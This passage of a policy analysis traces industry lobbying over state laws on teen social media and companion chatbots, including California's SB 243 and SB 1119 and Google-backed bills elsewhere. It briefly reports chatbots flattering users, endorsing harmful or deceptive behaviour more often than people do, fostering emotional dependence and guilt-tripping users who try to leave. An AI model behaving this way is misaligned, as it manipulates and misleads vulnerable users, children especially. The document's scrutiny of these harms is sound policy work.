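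Social media can severely harm some teenagers even if its average effect is small. The Los Angeles jury had to decide one woman's case, and the states' deception claims depended on whether Meta had misled the public, so neither case required proof that the average teenager suffers. A ban for everyone under 16 needs a broader justification, either that many teenagers are harmed a little or that lawmakers cannot protect the vulnerable ones with a narrower rule. The doubt about social media's average effect comes largely from independent academics, whereas tobacco companies invented doubt about a link that their own scientists accepted.

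### Objections to age checks

Civil-liberties groups often oppose the same bills as the companies, but for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, criticised the KIDS Act because platforms would have to find out which users are teenagers to avoid liability. Its analyst Joe Mullin expects them to rely on driving licences, passports, facial scans or software that guesses age from a user's activity, according to Roll Call. Adults would have to go through these checks too, and some would no longer be able to read or speak anonymously. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues that the government may punish people who misuse a website but may not redesign the places where people talk.

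These groups disagree with Meta on some points. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the app-store laws that Meta supports, and Meta has now agreed to the kind of age assurance the group warns about. Under the settlement, Meta has a year to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford whom Bansal and Hendrix interviewed, expects this to test how well age estimation works and how companies handle the people it misclassifies.

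## California: from the 2025 veto to the 2026 chatbot law

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, a strict one for minors and a milder one that mainly required notices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the strict bill that October and signed the milder one. Eleven months later he signed a law that revived much of what he had vetoed. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the strict bill, wrote to him in support of the new one.

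### Two bills in 2025

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, wrote the strict bill, AB 1064. It would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or violence, having sexually explicit exchanges, or putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

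Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, wrote the milder SB 243. It requires a company to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to keep a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of the later law, sets out SB 243's extra duties when a company knows a user is a minor. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

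SB 243 is mostly a disclosure rule, and its duties to minors apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. AB 1064 would have regulated the product itself. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies, so a company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that they are unforeseeable. A strict reading of AB 1064 might have kept almost every companion chatbot away from minors.

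### How SB 243 changed sides

SB 243 began as a tougher bill with support from child-safety groups. During the summer, legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits, delayed some of the bill's duties, and exempted certain video-game characters and smart speakers. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, later told the Assembly committee that legislators had removed the audits "following industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of exposing company secrets.

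Letters that Lima-Strong (2025) obtained for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* show that Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the bill shortly before the final vote. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a campaign group, also withdrew. The paediatricians warned that the weakened bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected.

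By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that had opposed both bills, came to prefer SB 243 as "more of a reasonable and tailored approach". The head of the Chamber of Progress, another trade association, called it "practical, targeted, and workable". Cigarette companies made a similar choice in 1965, when they accepted a weak warning label to avoid a stronger one.

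Not everyone in the industry agreed. TechNet still had concerns about SB 243, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. The coalition feared "speculative lawsuits", because SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Large companies can bear the cost of such lawsuits more easily than start-ups can.

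Padilla defended the amendments by arguing that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Two people briefed on the negotiations told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the late changes. Some of the changes that weakened the bill may therefore have been made to get Newsom's signature, whether or not lobbyists had asked for them.

### Lobbying budgets and classroom advertisements

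California requires organisations to report what they spend on lobbying. Lima-Strong collected the figures for the first half of 2025.

| Organisation | Lobbying, January to June 2025 | Position on AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | Opposed |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Opposed |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Opposed |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Opposed |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | Supported |
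| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | Supported |

The four industry groups spent almost $500,000, about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. These totals cover every bill each organisation worked on, but exclude lobbying by individual companies and any spending from July to September, the busiest months. Bauer-Kahan said she had never before seen an organisation hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

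AB 1064 passed the legislature with votes from both parties despite the money spent against it. Its opponents then had to persuade only the governor to veto it.

The American Innovators Network also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, spending more than $50,000 over three months on over 90 advertisements about California politics, more than two dozen of them against AB 1064. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen more. The advertisements claimed that the bill would "hurt classrooms" and that "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future". Tobacco companies had also preferred to talk about harm to other people rather than their own costs.

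Whether the bill would have hurt classrooms depended on its definition of a companion chatbot. It probably would not have covered a homework helper that answered algebra questions, but it might have covered a tutoring chatbot that remembered a pupil and asked how they were feeling.

### The case for a veto

CCIA made the fullest case against AB 1064 in a letter to Newsom on 19 September 2025, sent on behalf of five organisations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship, remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. CCIA (2025) argued that most chatbots remember context and will discuss personal matters if asked. It added that even asking whether a user needs anything might count as asking about an emotion,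 because a desire can be one.

That last step is strained, since few judges would treat an offer of help as a question about feelings. CCIA's other example is better, because the bill could well have covered a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state, a practice mental health professionals often recommend.

The letter also objected on free speech grounds. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and CCIA argued that 16- and 17-year-olds have especially strong rights to receive information. CCIA also argued that companies would have to check ages to be sure of keeping minors out, which would reduce adults' privacy, and that the right to sue would encourage lawyers to stretch the bill's vague terms.

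CCIA then estimated that, in the worst case, the state would lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion in revenue a year. It took forecasts that AI would raise economic output by 1% to 15%, assumed that tax revenue would rise in proportion, and applied those percentages to California's annual revenue of about $266 billion. The estimate holds only if a law about children's companion chatbots prevents all of the growth that AI would bring to California.

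In a milder scenario, CCIA assumed that 2,000 AI jobs would leave California. At $200,000 a job and a tax rate of 7.25%, the state would lose $29 million a year in income tax. CCIA estimated that lost tax on shares could add as much as $15 million. It gave no evidence that any company planned to move those jobs.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October. In his veto message, he called the behaviour the bill targeted "abhorrent", but said its restrictions were so broad they might accidentally produce "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

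Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that these remarks echoed the trade associations' criticisms. That is some evidence of influence, but Newsom could have reached the same view by reading "not foreseeably capable" in the bill. The passages of his message that the committee quotes do not include CCIA's tax estimates. He also faced pressure from the other side, since California's attorney general supported AB 1064 and Newsom's wife had spoken in favour of regulation at an event organised by its supporters.

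About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, the best-known specialist in companion AI, announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, voluntarily adopting something close to the ban that Newsom had feared. The veto helped companies with general-purpose assistants more, because they wanted to keep teenagers as users.

### Rival ballot measures

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed the California Kids AI Safety Act as a ballot initiative. California voters can pass a law this way if enough of them sign a petition to put it on the ballot. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the measure went further than AB 1064. It would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, banned some chatbot behaviour, required safety audits, and let minors sue for harm they suffered.

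OpenAI filed a competing measure on 5 December 2025. The measure's main requirements, as Ballotpedia (2025) describes them, were already in SB 243: telling minors that a companion chatbot is an AI, keeping a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and reporting each year to a state office.

OpenAI therefore had little to gain from its measure becoming law. But CalMatters reported that, under the terms of each measure, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. That meant a mild measure with an appealing title could have cancelled a strict one even if voters approved both, which is why critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative. The filing also gave OpenAI something to bargain with.

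On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their separate ballot measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure and called it the strongest of its kind in the country. James Steyer, its chief executive, said two competing measures would have confused voters.

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explaining the partnership. He said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI needed that trust because families were suing it over suicides and other harms they linked to ChatGPT. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had also written to OpenAI and other companies to demand stronger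 protections, including independent audits.

### What the merged measure gave up

The merged measure dropped bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. It also dropped the right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, put the maximum penalties at $1,000 per violation and $10,000 per wilful violation.

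OpenAI made concessions too. The measure required companies to estimate users' ages, pay for annual independent audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. It applied to chatbots for the general public, and Common Sense named ChatGPT as an example. SB 243 included neither the audits nor the advertising limits, so OpenAI had gone well beyond its December proposal.

But the measure's limits on attachment were narrower than its sponsors suggested. Both said it would prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026), the official text filed by the measure's lawyers, required companies to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, involved telling the child to engage in sexual conduct, or "materially interfere[d]" with real relationships. A chatbot could have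 told a 14-year-old that it loved them without clearly breaking this rule.

On 4 February eight child-safety and technology policy groups sent legislators a detailed critique. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected most strongly to the definition of "severe harm", which shaped the required risk assessments. The definition covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so it left out psychological harm. They also argued that the measure would block class actions under any law over harm to children from AI. If so, it would have protected OpenAI from lawsuits that families could already bring.

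Some of their other objections were weaker. They suggested that an exemption for systems used solely by businesses might cover ChatGPT, which seems unlikely given its hundreds of millions of ordinary users. They also thought OpenAI might escape the privacy rules as a nonprofit, although California had already agreed to let it restructure as a public benefit corporation.

The groups also objected to how hard the measure would be to change. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed it as an ordinary law, though early news reports had described it as an amendment to the state constitution. Legislators would still have needed a two-thirds vote to amend it, and could have made only changes that furthered its purposes. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett, who signed the letter, warned that the state would be unable to return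 in a year or two to deal with new dangers. Tobacco companies had also tried to block future rules by persuading states to take powers away from town councils.

### A coalition that left out its sponsor's name

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. That is about 20 times what the four industry groups spent on lobbying in the first half of 2025, though OpenAI may never have spent most of it. A ballot campaign in California can cost far more. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a measure about their drivers' employment status.

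A committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition ran the campaign. Several child-safety groups told the *San Francisco Standard* that the coalition had asked for their support without making clear that OpenAI was paying for it. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the coalition's website and marketing did not mention OpenAI, and the leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" on learning of the company's role. At least two groups left the coalition, according to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

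OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign finance form that an OpenAI executive signed on 22 January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". A campaigner could have found this in the state's records, but few people check a campaign finance database before replying to an email.

Futurism called the coalition a front group. The term fits its outreach, because the coalition presented itself to possible allies as a child-safety organisation and did not make its funding clear. The coalition differs from the tobacco industry's National Smokers Alliance in that Common Sense Media, an established advocacy group, had publicly announced the measure with OpenAI. The secrecy also lost OpenAI some of the trust Lehane had hoped to gain.

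Gizmodo suggests a further motive, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a stake in a business that verifies people's identities online. The measure gives little support for this theory, because it would have let companies estimate ages with their own software or rely on a signal from a phone's operating system, without buying anything from an outside firm.

### Back to the legislature

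Common Sense Media met opponents of the measure in February, and the sponsors then put it on hold to negotiate with legislators. On 18 March a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the measure completely. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospital stays. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, quotes its central argument: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." By July, according to the Assembly committee, the sponsors had halted the effort.

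Their measure still shaped the law that followed. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill adopted its framework of age assurance, risk assessments, audits and parental controls. Bauer-Kahan, who had written the vetoed AB 1064, and Assembly member Buffy Wicks joined as co-authors. The lawmakers named the bill Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

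Common Sense Media and several groups that had attacked the ballot measure supported the bill when the Assembly committee considered it on 1 July. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it, and the American Innovators Network also opposed it. OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents, but on 28 August it wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill.

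The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

### What changed over the summer

The table compares the January ballot measure with two versions of SB 1119. The June column comes from the Assembly committee's analysis, and the last column comes from the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

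| | Ballot measure, January | SB 1119, 25 June | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat memory** | Parents can control it | Off by default, with chats deleted within 48 hours | Off by default, with exceptions, especially from age 16 |
| **Time limits** | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two hours a day by default | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| **Push notifications** | No default | Off during set hours | Off by default |
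| **Flattery** | No specific rule | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No "excessive praise or flattery" |
| **Romance** | Limited only in some cases | No explicit rule | No romantic interest in a child |
| **Audits** | Every year | Every year | Every two years, with the first due by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| **Families' right to sue** | None under the measure | Yes, including punitive damages | Yes, with higher thresholds and no mention of punitive damages |
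| **Maximum state penalty** | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful, per violation | $5,000, or $15,000 if intentional, per child | Same as in June |

Companies gained the most from changes to the audit rules. The June version of the bill required them to send full audit reports to the attorney general, who could share them with researchers under confidentiality agreements. The final law requires only a summary, unless the attorney general has cause to ask for more, and it removes the researchers' access. But companies must publish a short summary of each audit. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that wanted a stronger bill overall, had also recommended auditing every two years.

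Families can still sue, but only if a child suffers actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Removing punitive damages matters because they punish a company beyond what a victim has lost, and they made up half of the jury's award in the Los Angeles social media trial. SB 1119 still lets families bring claims under other laws, whereas the ballot measure might have blocked class actions under all of them.

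The rule about notifying parents also became weaker. In June the bill required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. But the law's text lets companies that find a credible and imminent threat either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

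TechNet had complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, and legislators removed the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties to known minors. As a side effect, families lose the right to claim at least $1,000 per violation of those duties and must prove actual damages under the new ones. The deletion also has no start date of its own, so it should take effect in January 2027, as most new Californian laws do. For the six months after that, companies may have no specific duty to remind children to take breaks.

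Several changes went against the industry. The June version did not clearly prohibit simulated romance or affection. A teachers' union, a parents' group and the Children's Advocacy Institute asked for a prohibition, and the committee's staff suggested adding one. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules on attachment are among the strongest in any of the Californian texts, but they apply only to minors.

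The law also keeps "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" among the risks that companies must assess. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called this nearly impossible to interpret.

The new wording on flattery is harder to judge. Under the June wording, a reply broke the rule if its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement by validating the user, to the point of impairing the user's judgement. The coalition called this subjective and asked legislators to prohibit specific conduct instead. The law now covers praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", so nobody has to prove that a company wanted more engagement. But the new wording may not cover a chatbot that reinforces a false belief without praising anyone. That could matter because, in research by Cheng and colleagues that the committee cites, AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful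 or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

SB 1119 requires companies to use age information from the user's device or app store, or else apply the children's protections to everyone. They can no longer wait to apply those protections until they know that a user is a minor. But the law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including its exemptions for some game characters and smart speakers. Campaigners had objected to these in 2025, when the exemptions drew little attention outside the legislature.

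### Why memory mattered to OpenAI

A chatbot with memory can refer to what a user told it last week. This makes it a better tutor and a more convincing friend, which is why companion apps charge extra for memory. The June version of SB 1119 would have put every child's account into a mode that deleted conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent agreed to memory.

The law still turns memory off by default, but it no longer counts some kinds of stored information as memory. A company may keep what it needs to protect the child, identify the user or "enable user preferences", including educational settings. Users aged 16 or 17 can return to saved conversations if the company does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The law also appears to let companies turn on full memory by default for this age group, if they have effective safeguards to stop memory from weakening the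 chatbot's other protections.

These exceptions suit OpenAI, which had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version it applies automatically to users it identifies as minors. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, criticised it because long-term memory was on unless parents used controls to restrict it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. The June text would have reversed that default for every teenager.

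OpenAI (2026) raised memory twice in its two-page letter to Newsom. It called memory "integral" to ChatGPT for Teens, saying that it helps the chatbot recognise worrying patterns and support learning over time. It also praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". OpenAI listed age checks, audits and parental controls among the provisions it supported, but not the time limits, the rule on flattery or the right to sue. It ended by saying it looked forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law takes effect, which suggests that it has not finished lobbying over them.

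The exceptions match OpenAI's letter, but that does not prove OpenAI wrote them. TechNet had already argued publicly that deleting every child's conversations made no sense for a 17-year-old using an assistant for school work, and the exceptions mention educational settings and users over 16. OpenAI also may not have gotten everything it wanted. Its letter treats memory as part of the product for ages 13 to 17, but under the law memory stays off for 13- to 15-year-olds unless a parent turns it on.

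There was also a good reason to drop the 48-hour rule. Automatic deletion could have destroyed chat records before a parent knew to look for them, and those records are the main evidence of what a chatbot said to a child who later came to harm. The law instead requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it.

### Capture, compromise or a burden on rivals?

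SB 1119 is stricter than the text OpenAI accepted in January on almost every point in the table, which suggests that OpenAI did not control the result. The law has higher penalties, default time limits, a broader definition of harm and a right to sue, which OpenAI's own measure had left out. OpenAI did better when it negotiated privately with one advocacy group than when legislators held hearings and heard from many. Still, the changes to audits, punitive damages and memory fit the idea that industry captured the law, as does the law's origin in a measure that OpenAI had helped to negotiate.

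Compromise explains more of the record. Wicks said the bill's authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders", according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The final text contains concessions to both sides. Adam Raine's parents, who were suing OpenAI, called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". But a negotiated text can still favour whoever has the most lobbyists, and legislators have not published who proposed each amendment. How much of the industry accepted the final version is also unclear, since TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in July.

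OpenAI's change of position is easier to explain than the wording of the law. In 2025 it could hope that Newsom would veto AB 1064. By January 2026 it faced lawsuits, pressure from attorneys general and a ballot measure that the governor could not veto. Newsom had also promised to support a new bill, so opposing all regulation was no longer realistic. Meta had likewise come to support limits on teenagers' use of social media after its other choices became worse.

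OpenAI could also support the law without changing much. Its rules for users under 18 already prohibited romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims that ChatGPT was human or sentient. The company also had parental controls and software to estimate ages. Philip Morris had likewise supported federal tobacco regulation that it expected to hurt its competitors more. The American Innovators Network warned that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups.

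The audit rule, however, favors smaller companies, exempting those with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Character.AI had revenue of about $64 million a year before its bankruptcy, and the projected revenue of all companion apps combined was well below the threshold. Companion app specialists will therefore avoid audits for years, while OpenAI has to pay for them. The Legislative Analyst's Office mentioned no such exemption in its summary of the ballot measure, so small companies seem to have done better in the legislature than in OpenAI's negotiations with Common Sense.

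Small companies that admit minors must still meet the law's other requirements, including risk assessments, crisis protocols and tests of their parental controls. If compliance cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), it would equal about 1.6% of Character.AI's former revenue and a negligible share of OpenAI's. A small company can avoid most of these requirements by excluding minors, as Character.AI has already done for open-ended chat. Teenagers who want a chatbot to talk to would then have fewer specialist apps and more reason to use ChatGPT.

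## Google and the near-identical state chatbot bills

California's chatbot law came out of months of hearings and negotiation, but a company can also influence a law before any hearing by giving a legislator wording for the bill, one form of the subsidy Hall and Deardorff described. In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho introduced chatbot bills so similar that somebody had probably supplied a common text. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that Google had publicly supported three of them.

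### Oregon's law and its right to sue

Transformer compared the six bills with Oregon's SB 1546, which the legislature passed on 5 March. Nobody publicly testified against the Oregon bill, according to *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) borrows from California's SB 243 but does more to limit users' attachment to chatbots.

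If a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence. The companion also must not answer a goodbye with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. Several of the replies De Freitas and colleagues tested would break this rule. The most effective one, a promise of one more thing before the user goes, probably would not, because it doesn't express distress or appeal for sympathy.

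Under Oregon's law, as under SB 243, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the court can make the company pay a winning user's legal fees. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the law gives the attorney general no power to enforce it. A company that breaks the law therefore faces no penalty under it unless an injured user sues.

### The same clauses in six states

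Hawaii held a hearing on its bill on 10 February, almost a month before Oregon's bill passed, so the other states did not copy Oregon's finished law. The bills more likely share an earlier source.

The Colorado and Hawaii bills share a drafting slip that two offices are unlikely to have made independently. Colorado's bill refers to a statement that "simulates a romantic or sexual innuendo", and Hawaii's to "statements that simulate romantic or sexual innuendos". The wording makes little sense, because an innuendo is not something one simulates. Oregon's bill has a grammatical version, covering statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo".

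Transformer found three main differences between the six bills and Oregon's law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of a larger service. The bills also restricted private lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone, and worded the duties to minors more cautiously.

| | Oregon, as passed | Colorado, as introduced | Hawaii, in March | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
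| **Chatbot inside a larger service** | No general exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Who enforces** | Injured users | Attorney general | Attorney general; Google read one clause of the February draft as also allowing private suits | Attorney general |
| **When duties to minors begin** | Company "knows or has reason to believe" | Company "knows or has reasonable certainty" | "Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | User is an account holder and a minor |

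The differences in the last row affect which children are protected. If a user mentions an eighth-grade maths test, a company in Oregon has reason to believe that it is talking to a child, so its duties begin. In Colorado it could have argued that it was not reasonably certain. Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2311* (2026) defines an account holder as someone who has or opens an account or profile, so a child using the chatbot as a guest would have had no special protection. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such wording a "technical loophole".

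Colorado's bill set the same $1,000 penalty per violation as Oregon's law, but the two differ in who decides whether to bring a case. Jaisimha told Transformer that an attorney general may lack the staff or money, as happened to Belgium's gambling regulator with loot boxes. But officials sometimes do act. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

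### Which products would Colorado's bill have covered?

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), introduced on 19 February, applied to any publicly available AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", with listed exemptions. The table shows how this wording applies to some well-known products.

| Product | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Replika, Nomi | Covered | Conversation is the product |
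| ChatGPT, the Gemini app | Covered | Public chatbots without an exemption |
| Grok's companions in the Grok app | Covered | The app is itself a chatbot |
| Grok inside X | Exempt | Feature of an app that is not a chatbot |
| Meta's AI characters inside Instagram | Exempt | Same |
| Gemini inside Google Docs or Maps | Exempt | Same |
| Alexa on a smart speaker | Exempt | Voice assistant for a consumer device |
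| An algebra tutor | Probably exempt | "Narrow and discrete topic" |

Exempting Google Docs makes sense because a tool that summarises reports is unlikely to become a teenager's confidant. The case for exempting Instagram is much weaker, because a 14-year-old could have had much the same conversation with a character there as with one on Nomi, yet only Nomi's maker would have had any legal duty to the child. The carve-out would have helped Meta at least as much as Google.

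Colorado's legislators noticed the problem, and on 5 May a Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) without objection. The amendment exempted a feature inside another app only if the feature was not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence, and was not part of a social media platform. The law would still exempt Gemini in Docs but would cover Meta's characters. The committee added this as a new item on the list of exemptions, which suggests that the House had already removed the original.

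The amendment also extended the duties from companies that develop a chatbot to any company that offers one to consumers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the final act requires companies to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages, which the February bill did not. The governor signed it on 29 May. In March industry had supported the bill and advocates had opposed it, but by May the advocacy group Healthier Colorado had published *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026).

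### Google's eight requests in Hawaii

Google's written testimony for the Hawaii hearing, filed with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), is the most detailed record of what the company wanted. Google supported the bill and said Gemini already had safeguards to stop it from claiming sentience or simulating human-like relationships with users under 18. It argued that a law could hold the whole industry to a "responsibility floor". Like OpenAI in California, Google was supporting rules it already largely followed.

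Google also needed to repair its reputation. In March testimony on the same bill, the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) supported keeping under-18s off companion-style AI altogether. Imua Alliance, which campaigns against sexual exploitation, reminded legislators that in January Google and Character.AI had settled a Florida mother's lawsuit over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

Google then asked for eight changes. The most important were to:

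- remind minors that they are talking to an AI every three hours, not every hour;
- delete a clause that Google believed would let users sue;
- drop guests who use a chatbot without an account;
- leave out chatbots built into other services, such as Google Maps and Docs;
- give companies a year to prepare.

Google had decent reasons for some of these requests. A three-hour interval would match the California and New York laws and avoid what Google called an "unworkable patchwork", an argument that companies also make for federal pre-emption. Google's point about guests was only partly right, because a company can't easily offer parental controls to someone without an account, but it can tell a guest that Gemini is an AI or give them the number of a crisis line.

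Google asked legislators to delete the enforcement clause. The state's consumer office asked them to strengthen it so that the office's own lawyers could bring cases, and to pay for a technologist who could help those lawyers understand the systems.

Google listed the limits on romantic and sentient personas among its reasons for supporting Hawaii's bill. But the state's attorney general recommended deleting them, because terms such as "simulate emotional dependence" were undefined and the limits might infringe free speech.

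Google seems to have won the exclusion for built-in chatbots at first, since Transformer counted Hawaii's bill among those with it by mid-March. Google did worse in the final law. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list Hawaii's reminders for minors as hourly. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the law was already in force on 1 September, so companies did not get the one-year delay. They also found that Hawaii was the only one of the twelve states with no exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

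The rest of the industry did not follow Google. NetChoice (2026), whose members include Google, opposed the same bill in March, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds tools on other companies' models, complained that it would be liable for flaws in models it could not change. The Colorado bill explicitly protected the developer of an underlying model when another company built the chatbot, and an Arizona House of Representatives (2026) summary describes similar protection in Arizona. This protection would favour Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models.

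### Did Google write the bills?

Nobody has shown that Google drafted the near-identical state chatbot bills. Transformer found that the bills were similar, that Google supported those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the text at a second Hawaii hearing in March. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer questions about who drafted the carve-outs. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply "full bill text and amendments" and then recruit local groups to support it, but she offered no document showing that Google had done so with these bills.

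Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, another trade association that includes Google, had not seen a model bill, but he said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. That consistency would explain the similar carve-outs, but not the shared mistake about innuendo, which suggests a common draft. Google's eight requests make it unlikely that Google wrote the Hawaii bill exactly as introduced, though it could have supplied an earlier version that Hawaii's drafters changed.

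Google's opponents also supply draft legislation. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) is a model bill endorsed by consumer and child-safety groups in several states. Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Newsom had vetoed much the same standard in California's AB 1064. The practical difference is that EPIC put its name on its draft, so a legislator who uses it knows where it came from.

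If Google did supply the text, it had mixed success:

| Bill | Google's public position, by March | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Supported, with amendments | Signed, without several of the changes Google wanted |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Supported | Vetoed in June |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Supported | Stalled in committee |
| Colorado HB 1263 | None reported | Signed, after legislators strengthened it |
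| Georgia SB 540 | None reported | Signed |
| Idaho SB 1297 | None reported | Signed |

Nebraska passed a different chatbot bill, LB 525. It uses the same broad definition as Colorado's bill, so it may retain some of the common text.

### Do the definitions catch homework helpers?

Trade associations concentrated on the definition of a companion chatbot, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. State laws use three main versions.

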